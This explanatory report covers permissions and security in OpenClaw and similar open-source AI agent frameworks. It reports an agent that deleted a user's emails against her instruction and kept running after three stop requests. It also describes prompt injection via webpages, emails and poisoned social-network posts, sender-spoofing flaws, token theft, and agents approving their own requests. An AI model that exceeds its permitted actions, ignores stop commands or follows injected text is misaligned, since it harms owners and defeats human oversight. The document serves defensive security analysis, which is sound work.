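# Permissions and security in open-source AI agent tools, and how regulators have responded

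## What an open-source AI agent can do, and where its permissions come from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It can draft an email but cannot send one, because it has no connection to a mail account. An agent framework is the software that provides such connections. It passes information to the model, runs the actions the model chooses and enforces any limits the owner has set. OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram and Signal, became the best-known agent framework in early 2026.

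Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, divide what such software adds to a model into planning, memory and tool use. Planning means breaking a task into steps and revising them as results come in. Memory keeps information from one conversation to the next, usually in files or a database. Tool use means calling on other software, such as a search engine, a calendar, a browser or the command line. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent built on a large language model (LLM) more briefly: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt his definition in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. In this loop, the agent receives the result of its last action and chooses the next one, whereas a simple chatbot stops after answering.

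The OpenClaw team gives the example of your brother messaging you to ask which iPad you bought for your father. You tell the agent to find the answer and send it to him. To do this, the agent has to read his private message, search your mailbox and write to him in your name. Each step needs a permission, which is a rule that lets an agent perform a kind of action on a given resource. An agent with no permissions is safe but useless, so the practical question is how many it should have and who decides.

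### How OpenClaw arose

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. The project was later called CLAWDIS and then Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Steinberger renamed it OpenClaw three days later.

Interest in OpenClaw grew very quickly. On GitHub, where most open-source developers share code, users star projects they like. OpenClaw had 247,000 stars at the beginning of March 2026 and more than 360,000 in May, when Pirch and colleagues ranked it sixth on the site. Stars measure interest rather than the number of copies in use.

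In February Steinberger said he would join OpenAI and announced plans for a foundation to look after the project. The OpenClaw Foundation is now a US non-profit whose stated purpose is to keep the software open and independent. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions.

The OpenClaw team released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. It counted 933 contributors to the release and over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), roughly half of all the project had ever accepted. Before that, the team had shipped 106 releases in 230 days. At that pace, a security study can easily describe code the project has since replaced.

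One aim of OpenClaw 2.0 was to make setup easier. According to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), the setup process can now detect resources the user already has. The OpenClaw announcement lists these as ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, language models on the user's own machine, and API keys, which are secret strings that an online service uses to recognise a customer's software. An API key is one kind of credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves the right to use an account or service. The team also removed some configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup so that people could start their first conversation sooner. As a result, a newcomer can have a working agent before thinking about what it should be able to access.

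### What the open licence changes

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone inspect, modify, run and share the code without asking the project. Chinese developers have adapted the software to work with DeepSeek models and domestic messaging apps, and the technology companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on it.

Whoever installs an open-source agent controls that copy. A company that hosts an assistant on its own servers can decide which accounts the assistant may connect to, withdraw a risky feature overnight, or cut off a customer. The OpenClaw Foundation chooses the default settings and publishes fixes, but the owner of each copy decides whether to install them and can change or delete any check in the code. Companies that supply the language model can refuse to serve a customer, but they lose that power if the owner switches to a model that runs locally,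 which OpenClaw supports.

Because the code is open, outsiders can read it and report flaws, but attackers can read it too. Pirch and colleagues therefore assume an adversary who knows the source code, the default configuration, the names of the tools and the usual locations of files. Under this assumption, which is also standard in operating systems research, a protection has to work even when everybody knows how it works.

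OpenClaw has many relatives. Pirch and colleagues divide them by what their designers put first, and pick the project with the most stars in each group:

- OpenClaw itself represents the frameworks that aim for the widest range of features.
- IronClaw puts security first and accepts fewer features in return.
- Nanobot keeps its code small, so that a person can read and audit it. Small code does not by itself isolate anything.
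- NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia, wraps an existing agent in a restricted environment instead of rewriting it.

Some open-source agents, such as OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are built for programmers. Goose, from the payments company Block, is a general framework that the Linux Foundation (2025) describes as "local-first", meaning it runs mainly on the user's own machine.

### One request, step by step

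To show how these systems work, Pirch and colleagues use the example of a user asking an agent to record next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw installation sends this request through Telegram.

The message first reaches a channel adapter, code that handles one messaging service. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that the adapter checks the sender against an allowlist. An allowlist names the people, commands or sites that the owner permits, and the software refuses everything else. In OpenClaw's documented pairing mode, an unknown sender receives a short code, and the software does not process the message until the owner approves the code. The sender then joins the allowlist. Here the sender is the owner, so the message passes.

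The message then goes to the gateway, OpenClaw's central process, which authenticates connections and routes messages and tool calls. The gateway queues the message with others from the same conversation, so that two runs do not interfere with each other, and then passes it to the part of the program that communicates with the model.

The agent runtime then assembles the text that the model will read. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the standing instructions consist of a base text, material from installed skills, and context files. The runtime adds the conversation so far, the new request, descriptions of the available tools, and relevant memories, such as the user's city, which the model needs to look up the right forecast.

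A skill is an add-on of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers in a typical skill: a description that helps the agent recognise when the skill applies, the instructions themselves, and supporting material such as templates or scripts. The model reads the skill and then chooses tools as it goes, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it is used. Pirch and colleagues say it is a common misconception that the computer follows a skill line by line, like a fixed recipe. Anybody can write a skill, and some people have written malicious ones.

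Next the runtime sends the assembled text to the model, which often runs on a company's servers. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to do something, in this case to query a weather service for a certain place and week. The request has no effect outside the model until the runtime checks its form and runs the tool. The runtime then adds the forecast to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which may now ask for a new file containing the forecast. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the software reaches a limit. The limits are loose, and OpenClaw's default settings allow a single attempt by a model to run for 48 hours.

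Many tools do one narrow thing, such as reading a file. One tool is far broader because it runs terminal commands, and OpenClaw puts a separate check in front of it. That check applies if the model uses a command to build the spreadsheet. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the check as a combination of a general policy, an allowlist of commands and an optional approval step, in which the agent waits for a person to agree before it acts. All of them must permit the command. On an ordinary installation, however, the policy starts at "full" and the setting for asking starts at "off", so the command needs neither a match on the allowlist nor a person's approval.

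The command then runs. It may do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. Without a sandbox, it runs directly on the user's machine "with full filesystem and process access", according to Suwansathit and colleagues. The result goes back to the model, which writes a closing message, and the gateway delivers that message to Telegram.

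The model receives the owner's request, the skills, the memories and the results of earlier tool calls as one text, and has to distinguish the instructions from the rest. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model wrongly treats as instructions. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a webpage containing a hidden order to disclose private information. Checking the sender does not prevent this, because the owner did ask for the summary and the hostile text arrived later, as the result of a tool call.

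Frameworks usually address this by including strict rules in the agent's standing instructions. Pirch and colleagues argue that such rules work only through the model, so later text can override them. Text cannot override a permission set in the software. For example, if the runtime has no tool for sending mail and no other route to the mail account, nothing written on a webpage can make the agent send mail.

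### Whose rights the agent uses

Operating systems attach rights to user accounts. When a person starts a program, it normally runs with that person's rights, so it can open the same files, start the same programs and use the same network. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the gateway's own machine without prompts. By default, then, the agent has the rights of the account it runs under, which on a personal computer is usually the account that installed it. The operating system treats the agent's commands like the owner's. If the account can delete a file, so can the agent, and if the account has administrator rights, the agent has a way to get them too.

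Credentials are the other source of an agent's power, and they let it act beyond the owner's computer. The gateway keeps the tokens and logins for the owner's messaging services and the model provider, and OpenClaw's security guide shows that many of these are stored in files under the owner's home directory. An agent that holds a token for a mail account can do whatever the token allows in that account. Much the same is true when an agent uses a browser that is already logged in to the owner's shop or bank account, because the website processes the agent's requests as the owner's.

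On Android and iOS, an app declares the permissions it needs, and the user must grant them before the app can reach the camera or contacts. Pirch and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for agents, in which a weather skill could not read private email and a spreadsheet skill could not use the command line freely. They found little of this in practice in May 2026. Even IronClaw, the security-focused project in their comparison, had only four permissions for its sandboxed tools.

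Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A program that records a weather forecast, for example, needs only one web service and one file. A coarse permission, by contrast, covers far more actions or resources than the task needs. The full rights of a user account are about as coarse as a permission can be.

OpenClaw's developers defend its default of running commands without approval prompts. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the product as an assistant for one trusted operator, or for a team whose members trust each other, and calls the lack of prompts "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". This defense has some merit, because the owner could type the same commands by hand, and an assistant that asks before every command soon stops saving time.

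But the same document distinguishes trusting the owner from trusting the model. It sets out an order of defence in which the owner decides first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then considers the model, assuming that somebody can manipulate it. The stated goal is that manipulation should have a "limited blast radius". This order is sound, but with the default settings a manipulated agent can reach everything the account can, so on a fresh installation the owner still has to set most of the limits on where it can act.

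Owners can limit an agent's access. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes three profiles: a personal agent with full access, a family or work agent that can only read, and a public agent with no access to files or the command line. An owner can also run the agent under a separate user account with few rights, so that it inherits fewer permissions. The OpenClaw guide recommends a dedicated account for an agent shared by a company's staff. It says that no setup is "perfectly secure" and advises people to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. By default, however, the agent starts with broad access to commands.

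### An illustration: the invoice assistant

In an invented example, a small firm sets up an agent to help with its invoices and gives it eight permissions, because they all seem to belong to the job. The agent can read, send and delete mail; read, write and delete files; and view and make payments.

On Monday the owner asks for a summary of unpaid invoices. The agent needs three rights to produce it. It has to read the mail that invoices arrive in, read the folder where the firm files them, and view past payments to see which invoices the firm has settled. It can give the summary in the chat, so it does not need the right to send mail. The agent does not need its other five rights for this task, but it still has them while it works.

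| Right the task does not need | If the agent makes a mistake | If someone deceives the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Send mail | It sends a customer a reminder about a bill the customer has already paid | It forwards invoices and account details to a stranger |
| Delete mail | It takes an invoice for a duplicate and removes it | It removes a message that would have exposed a fraud |
| Write files | It overwrites the ledger with wrong figures | It changes a supplier's bank details in the firm's records |
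| Delete files | It clears out a folder that held the only copy of some receipts | It destroys the records that an investigator would need |
| Make payments | It pays the same invoice twice | It pays an invoice for goods that nobody ordered |

An attacker can deceive the agent without breaking in, because anyone who knows the firm's address can send it an email and the agent's task includes reading incoming mail. If the model treats text in that email as an instruction, the agent can use all eight rights to carry it out. The rights also allow more harm in combination. Reading mail discloses nothing to outsiders unless the agent can also send something out, and a false payment is harder to discover once the message about it is gone.

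Suppose the firm now withdraws the five rights. The agent is no more intelligent and no harder to fool. It can still misread an amount, or list a fraudulent invoice as unpaid, and the owner may then pay it. But a person now has to make the payment, so the worst result of the agent's own actions is a bad summary, provided that it has no other way to act.

The eight rights in the illustration are harder to separate in an actual installation. An OpenClaw agent with unrestricted use of the command line can write and delete files through commands, whatever the settings of its file tools. If it can also find the credentials for the mail account or the payment service on the same disk, it may be able to use those too. A firm that wants only the three rights to remain would have to restrict commands as well as file tools, and give the agent read-only credentials for mail and payments.

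## Controlling who can give the agent instructions

OpenClaw's developers recommend deciding who can talk to the agent before adding other defences. They say most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Access problems, including exposed gateways and weak logins, were also the largest category of weaknesses (35.3%) in the user reports analysed in *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026). OpenClaw has one check for people who message the agent through a chat app and another for programs that connect directly to the gateway.

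### How OpenClaw checks a sender

To check a sender, the channel adapter compares details of the sender's account with the allowlist. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages:

- **Pairing**, the default, requires the owner to approve a new sender's code. The code expires after an hour, and no more than three requests can wait on one channel.
- **Allowlist** blocks unknown senders without offering them a code.
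- **Open** lets anyone write to the agent. The owner also has to add a wildcard to the allowlist, so changing one setting by accident is not enough.
- **Disabled** ignores all direct messages.

Group chats have a separate allowlist. The software first checks whether the agent accepts messages from the group and the sender, and then whether the message mentions the agent. A reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but a reply from an unlisted sender still fails the first check.

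These rules control who can trigger the agent, but not everything the model reads. If an approved person replies to a stranger's message, the model also receives the quoted text by default. Owners can filter out this text. OpenClaw's developers do not count its presence as a security flaw unless someone shows that it defeated another control.

Permission given under one rule can also carry over to another. The code-hosting company GitLab lists an advisory (a published notice of a flaw) about OpenClaw's iMessage adapter, which treated approval for direct messages as approval for group chats too. An owner who approved someone for private conversations also unknowingly let that person instruct the agent in a group.

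### Names that users can change

An allowlist's reliability also depends on which account detail the adapter checks. Messaging services usually give each account a permanent identifier and a name the user can change. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories for OpenClaw adapters that accepted the name as proof of identity. The affected services included Telegram, Discord, Google Chat, Matrix, iMessage, Feishu and Nextcloud Talk.

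Nextcloud Talk users can change their display names. OpenClaw's adapter checked both the sender's permanent identifier and display name against the allowlist, and accepted a match on either. A stranger could therefore pass the check by taking an approved person's display name, without breaking into their account.

On Telegram, the problem could arise without impersonation. Telegram gives each account a permanent number, but usernames are optional and users can give them up. If an owner approved a friend by username and the friend later dropped that username, the approval passed to whoever claimed it next.

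The developers had accepted names on purpose for convenience, since an owner knows a friend's username but probably not the friend's account number. One of the project's automated tests checked that a Telegram message from an approved username would get through. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to check that the software blocks such a message.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to how the project grew. Developers wrote each adapter separately, following the conventions of one messaging service, and had no shared code for checking identity. Each developer had to choose which field to use, and many chose the human-readable one. The researchers argue that a single shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws. That is plausible, since every affected service documents which of its identifiers are permanent. A mistake in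 shared code would have affected every channel, but the developers could have fixed it in one place.

The developers fixed the Nextcloud Talk and Telegram adapters mostly by removing code. They deleted the check that compared names and kept the one that compared permanent identifiers. On Telegram, this would have locked out people whom owners had approved by username, so they added a repair tool that looks up each username's numeric ID and rewrites the allowlist.

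OpenClaw no longer uses name matching by default, but owners who want the convenience can turn it back on. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* lists settings that do this for Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams and several other services. Each setting has "dangerously" in its name.

### How the gateway checks a program

The control panel is a web page where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. It connects directly to the gateway, as do phone apps and other programs, so the sender allowlist does not cover these connections. The gateway instead requires a shared token (a secret string) or a password, or relies on a proxy (an intermediary server) to verify the user first. If the owner has configured none of these, the gateway refuses the connection.

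A new browser or phone normally also needs approval as a device. The gateway automatically approves direct connections from its own computer, on the assumption that whatever runs there belongs to the owner.

That assumption fails when a proxy runs on the same machine, because traffic from the internet then reaches OpenClaw from a local address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes how this affected BlueBubbles, a channel that carries iMessage conversations. The adapter treated every local connection as authenticated, so an outsider who could reach the proxy could send messages to the agent without the password. The current gateway checks for signs of a proxy and treats a proxied connection as local only if the owner has configured that proxy.

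OpenClaw's developers describe access over the web interface with the shared token as "effectively all-or-nothing". A program that holds the token has the owner's full powers, even if it asks for fewer. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw that could leak the token. The control panel accepted a gateway address from a web link without checking it, so the browser could send the stored token to an attacker's server. Stealing this token is worse than stealing an ordinary website login, because the gateway also directs what the agent executes.

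Some clients do have narrower rights, but these limits have failed too. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), before version 2026.3.24 a client with permission to write but not to administer could change the allowlist of who may message the agent.

### When several people share one agent

Suppose a firm adds an agent to a Slack channel and gives it access to the payroll folder so that it can help the accountant. A trainee in the same channel asks the agent what everybody earns. The firm's file server would refuse a request from the trainee's account, but this request comes from the agent's account, so the server returns the file. The model might decline to answer, but the software's permissions don't require it to.

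The sender check works correctly in this example, since the trainee is an approved participant. But approval does not restrict which of the agent's tools a participant can use. In OpenClaw's words, everyone who can message an agent with tools "shares that agent's delegated tool authority". If the agent can run commands or use a browser, any participant can ask it to do so, within the limits that apply to the whole agent.

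By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one continuing session, which suits a single owner who switches between a phone and a laptop. But when several people write to the agent, one person's private exchange becomes part of the text the model uses to answer another. Owners can give each sender a separate session. The setup process once turned this on for new installations, but it now keeps the shared default. OpenClaw's built-in security audit recommends separate sessions when it detects several people writing to the agent.

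Nous Research's open-source Hermes Agent uses similar allowlists and pairing, and the company lists isolation between sessions as one of the agent's security layers. Separate sessions protect privacy, but they do not by themselves give each participant different rights to files or commands. In the payroll example, the trainee could still open a new session and ask for the file.

OpenClaw's developers recommend a separate gateway for each group of people who trust one another, preferably under its own operating system account or on its own machine. They now describe letting anyone in a private room instruct the agent as normal, provided the owner trusts the members. An earlier version of their guide described open groups as a last resort.

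This seems reasonable for a family or a small team. It is harder to maintain in a company, where people routinely add colleagues to channels and few think of it as granting access to files. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a few workspace channels accept every workspace member by default, so whoever can invite members also decides who can instruct the agent on those channels.

### Control panels on the open internet

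While the software was still called Moltbot, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly showed that outsiders could get into a copy through its internet-facing parts and reach whatever the owner had connected to it, including Signal messages. 404 Media reported the demonstration in *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own computer. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, explains why so many panels ended up online anyway. People wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cloud server and opened the gateway to outside connections. The panel then did not work over an unencrypted connection. Some owners put a proxy in front of it, which made outside traffic look local, while others turned off the device check. With that check off,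 the gateway still required a token or password, but Cruz found that it accepted a single letter.

Several security companies counted the OpenClaw instances exposed online. Censys, which scans the internet, published its first figure in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives another Censys figure for the end of March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported a count by SecurityScorecard's STRIKE team. Constantinescu (2026) later updated that count in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The highest number comes from Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks, who looked it up during an interview with VentureBeat, according to Claw Times.

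| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Method | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight, reported by Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scans of OpenClaw's default port, added together | More than 30,000 |
| Censys | 31 January | Search for the title of the control panel's web page | 21,639 |
| SecurityScorecard, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | About 9 February | Internet-wide scan | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses |
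| SecurityScorecard, reported by Constantinescu | 12 February | Continuing scan | More than 135,000 |
| Maor, reported by Claw Times | Late March | Live search of Censys data | Almost 500,000 |
| Censys, reported by CyberDesserts | 31 March | Responses that identified the software | 63,070 |

These figures do not form a single trend because they were counted differently. Bitsight added up every copy it saw over 13 days, including copies that had since gone offline, whereas Censys counted the copies it could see at one time. One internet address can also host several copies. Growth was fast in the last week of January, when Censys saw the total rise from around 1,000 to over 21,000. SecurityScorecard's later jump is harder to interpret, because a scan that covers more ports or recognises more versions also finds more copies.

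The two figures for late March differ by a factor of about eight, although both use Censys data. The lower figure is better evidence because it counts machines that answered a probe and that Censys identified as running OpenClaw. Maor's search may have matched more than that. The larger figure is nevertheless used more widely in the research literature. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites about 500,000 copies as evidence of the gap between OpenClaw's local design and its actual use.

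Most of the exposed panels that Censys could reach still required a token. A panel behind a strong token gives a visitor little more than a login page, unless the software has a flaw that bypasses the login. SecurityScorecard tried to measure that danger in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, and flagged 35.4% of the copies it observed as vulnerable to remote code execution, which means that an outsider could run programs on the machine.

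OpenClaw's developers have since closed some of these routes. The first version under the OpenClaw name removed the option to run the gateway with no authentication, but Cruz found people still installing the older Moltbot. The current gateway will not start with a blank password, or without authentication if it accepts outside connections. The audit warns about tokens and passwords under 24 characters. Container images, which package the software to run on servers, still accept outside connections by default, so their safety depends more on the login and the surrounding network. For personal use, OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends keeping the gateway local and reaching it through an encrypted tunnel or a private network.

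### The Moltbook database

An owner can secure the gateway and still lose control of an agent's account elsewhere. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Within days, O'Reilly found that the site's database was open to the public, and 404 Media reported his finding in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz independently found the same fault and published the figures that later coverage repeated.

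According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held 1.5 million access tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook's website contained a database key that any visitor could see. This is normal with the database service it used, provided developers also set rules on which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave any visitor access to the whole database. Its founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code.

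Wiz reported the fault on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook finished fixing it just under three hours later. The first fix protected the tokens, but visitors could still edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one.

The tokens gave control of Moltbook accounts but not of the owners' computers. However, some private messages contained keys for OpenAI's services that agents had shared with each other. The ability to edit posts was a separate danger because thousands of agents read the site. An outsider could have put a prompt injection in a popular post, and each agent would have fetched it as ordinary content.

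## Controlling which commands run, and when a person must approve

A message from an approved sender can still lead to a harmful action, because the model may misunderstand the request or follow hostile text it reads. OpenClaw therefore also checks what the agent tries to do. It first checks which tools the agent has. For terminal commands, it then checks an allowlist and any stored approvals and, if the settings require it, asks a person to approve the command.

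### Which tools the agent has

A tool policy lists the tools that an agent may or may not use. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a denied tool stays denied whatever other settings permit, and once an owner lists any allowed tools, the software refuses all others. Docker's *Permissions* describes similar rules for another agent tool, which applies denials first, then permissions, and then a default mode for everything else.

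According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, a read-only session leaves out OpenClaw's own tools for writing and editing files and also refuses terminal commands.

An agent that can run commands may still be able to change files when its file-editing tools are denied, because a tool policy blocks tools by name, not by what they can do. OpenClaw's developers therefore advise anyone who wants a read-only agent to deny the command tools as well, unless something else, such as a sandbox, prevents changes.

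### How a command passes the check

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five modes for commands that run directly on a machine:

| Mode | If the command is on the allowlist | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | It does not run | It does not run |
| Allowlist | It runs | It does not run |
| Ask | It runs | It waits for a person |
| Auto | It runs | A second model allows it once, refuses it or passes it to a person |
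| Full | It runs | It runs |

The default outside a sandbox is currently "full". The developers seem to have loosened the default during 2026. OSV's *OpenClaw*, a February advisory about the component that runs commands on Macs, lists "deny" as the default at that time.

Each agent has its own allowlist. An entry identifies a program by its name or its location on the disk, and can also restrict the arguments, which are the words after the program's name that specify what it should do. Without that restriction, the entry permits any use of the program. If a command chains several programs together, each one must match an entry. An optional setting for connected devices also accepts any program that a known skill refers to, which saves work but lets the skill's author influence which programs may run.

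In auto mode, a second language model reviews commands that are not on the allowlist. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* presents this as a compromise between constant prompts and running an agent with none, which is nicknamed "YOLO" ("you only live once"). The reviewer receives the command, the folder it would run in and some technical details. It can allow the command to run once, and if it is unsure, the request goes to a person. The reviewer could initially allow only low-risk commands, but the current version can also allow medium-risk ones. After three refusals in a row, the gateway asks a person.

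OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer. OpenAI says it changes only who answers the agent's requests, not what the agent is allowed to do. But such a reviewer is also a language model, and an attacker may have influenced the command it reads. OpenClaw's developers tell their reviewer to treat the command as untrusted data and to pass the request to a person if the text tries to give it orders, though the model may not follow these instructions.

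### Approval for one action, a session or all future use

When a request reaches a person, the prompt can let them allow it once, allow it always, or refuse it. Allowing it always permits much more than allowing it once.

Allowing a command once covers a single run of that exact request. OpenClaw records the command and its folder and, if the command runs a script, tries to record the script's contents too. It checks them again just before running the command and refuses if anything has changed. Otherwise, someone could swap the script after the owner approved it. If OpenClaw cannot identify the file it needs to check, it refuses to run the command based on an approval.

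If an owner chooses to always allow a command, the software stores that approval. For an ordinary command, the approval covers the same program with the same arguments in the same folder. Approvals from before version 2026.8.1 were not tied to a folder, and newer versions ignore them, so owners have to approve those commands again. An approval for a scheduled job also lapses if somebody makes a substantive change to the job. By default it has no end date, although owners can set one for future approvals.

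Some stored approvals are much broader. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools. In OpenClaw sessions that use Codex, permanently allowing an MCP tool covers every later use of it by that agent, with any arguments. If the tool makes payments, an owner who meant to approve one small payment has approved payments of any size to anyone.

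An administrator can give a session full permission, which lets the gateway run that session's commands without checking the approval rules. This suits long tasks, but it also covers anything the agent decides to do later in the session. If an owner revokes a stored approval for an MCP tool, the current session keeps using it until the owner restarts the software or opens a new session.

According to OpenClaw, the software refuses a command by default if nobody answers the approval request, though owners can choose a looser fallback. A scheduled job that needs approval at night fails immediately if no connected app can show the request.

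An agent that can control the mouse could try to approve its own requests. OpenClaw's Mac app keeps its approval panels out of the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's input while a request is waiting. These measures do not cover browser automation or other companies' automation software on the same machine. The developers therefore advise against relying on approvals if an untrusted model has unrestricted control of the computer.

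### What the text of a command leaves out

Allowlists, reviewing models and people approving commands all rely mainly on a command's text. But differently written commands can perform the same action, and what a command does can depend on the folder it runs in, the files there and the system's settings.

Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, 77 (16.4%) concerned OpenClaw's command check. They attribute this concentration to the assumption that software can identify a command by analysing its text. Researchers found several unrelated ways to make the check's interpretation of a command differ from what the computer would do. Fixing one does not fix the others, because the check still relies on that assumption.

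*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, points out that approval prompts show the user a command but not how it would affect their files. A short, familiar-looking command may run a script that does almost anything. OpenClaw's check for changed scripts helps ensure that the approved script is the one that runs, but the owner still has to open the script to learn what it does.

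The operating system checks a program's rights when the program tries to open or change a file, regardless of the command's wording. If the agent's account cannot write to a folder, a disguised command fails there just as an obvious one does. OpenClaw's developers say approvals reduce the risk of accidental execution but are not a "filesystem read-only policy", and they rely on the sandbox to limit side effects.

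The operating system can't check whether an agent's action is what the owner wants. If an agent has permission to change files in a folder, the system will let it delete the wrong one. A person who understands the task can catch that mistake if the approval prompt is clear and they read it.

### Telling the model to ask first

An owner who wants to approve an agent's actions can either tell the model to ask first or configure the software to wait for approval. The two can look the same in a chat window. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another agent framework, distinguishes between the software stopping a tool call that requires consent and the model choosing to ask the user a question.

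Only limits enforced by the software are permissions in the sense used so far. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, that written instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what the software allows. Claude Code, Codex and Goose enforce approvals in code, and so does OpenClaw when its owner turns them on.

The best-known failure of a written instruction involved Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026).

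The agent started deleting emails. Yue's screenshots show that she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

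Yue said the agent lost the original instruction during compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. The instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She was less sure why the agent then began deleting emails. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

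When asked about the error, Yue agreed that it was a "rookie mistake", according to PC Gamer. The mistake is easy to make because the successful trial on the test inbox did not show that the safeguard depended on the length of the conversation.

Yue's agent worked through terminal commands, so OpenClaw's command check could have stopped it. In ask mode, any command not on the allowlist would have waited for her approval, whether or not the model remembered the instruction. But an owner who allowlists a mail program so that the agent can search email may also be allowing it to delete email, if the same program does both and the entry does not restrict its arguments.

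### Tests of an added approval layer

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) built an extra approval layer for OpenClaw and tested it against 47 attack scenarios. The scenarios covered six kinds of attack, including disguised commands, hostile instructions in files and attempts to reach files outside the working folder. They ran each scenario with six language models, with and without the layer.

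The layer inspects each tool call before it runs. It checks the call against an allowlist of safe operations and a library of known danger signs, assesses the command's apparent intent, and allows high-risk tools to run only in a sandbox. It assigns a risk level based on these measures. Under the strict setting used in the tests, a person must approve any call of medium risk or above, and the layer refuses the call if nobody answers in time.

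| Model | Stopped without the layer | Stopped with the layer | Extra scenarios stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

The layer helped slightly with every model. Without it, 156 of the 282 attempts across the six models got through, and the layer stopped 18 of those, about one in nine. The choice of model made a far greater difference, with the best and worst 66 percentage points apart. These are older models, and current ones may score quite differently.

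Shan and colleagues give two reasons why so much got past the layer. It recognises known patterns, so a new variation can escape it, and it judges each tool call separately, so it can miss an attack made of harmless-looking steps. Attempts to reach files outside the working folder were especially hard to stop, and the defence's average success rate against them was only 17%. The researchers recommend containers or virtual machines for these attempts, which is consistent with the argument for setting limits below the level of text.

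Shan and colleagues call the layer "human-in-the-loop" but leave tests with human operators to future work. Their results therefore show how often the software recognised a dangerous action, but do not measure whether a tired or hurried owner would have refused it. *ClawGuard* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which unclear tool calls wait in a queue for the user to judge, and the software blocks them if the user does not respond.

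In August, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways for users to control an AI assistant's actions, with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. The second saw only the actions that a reviewing model had not already allowed. The third began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

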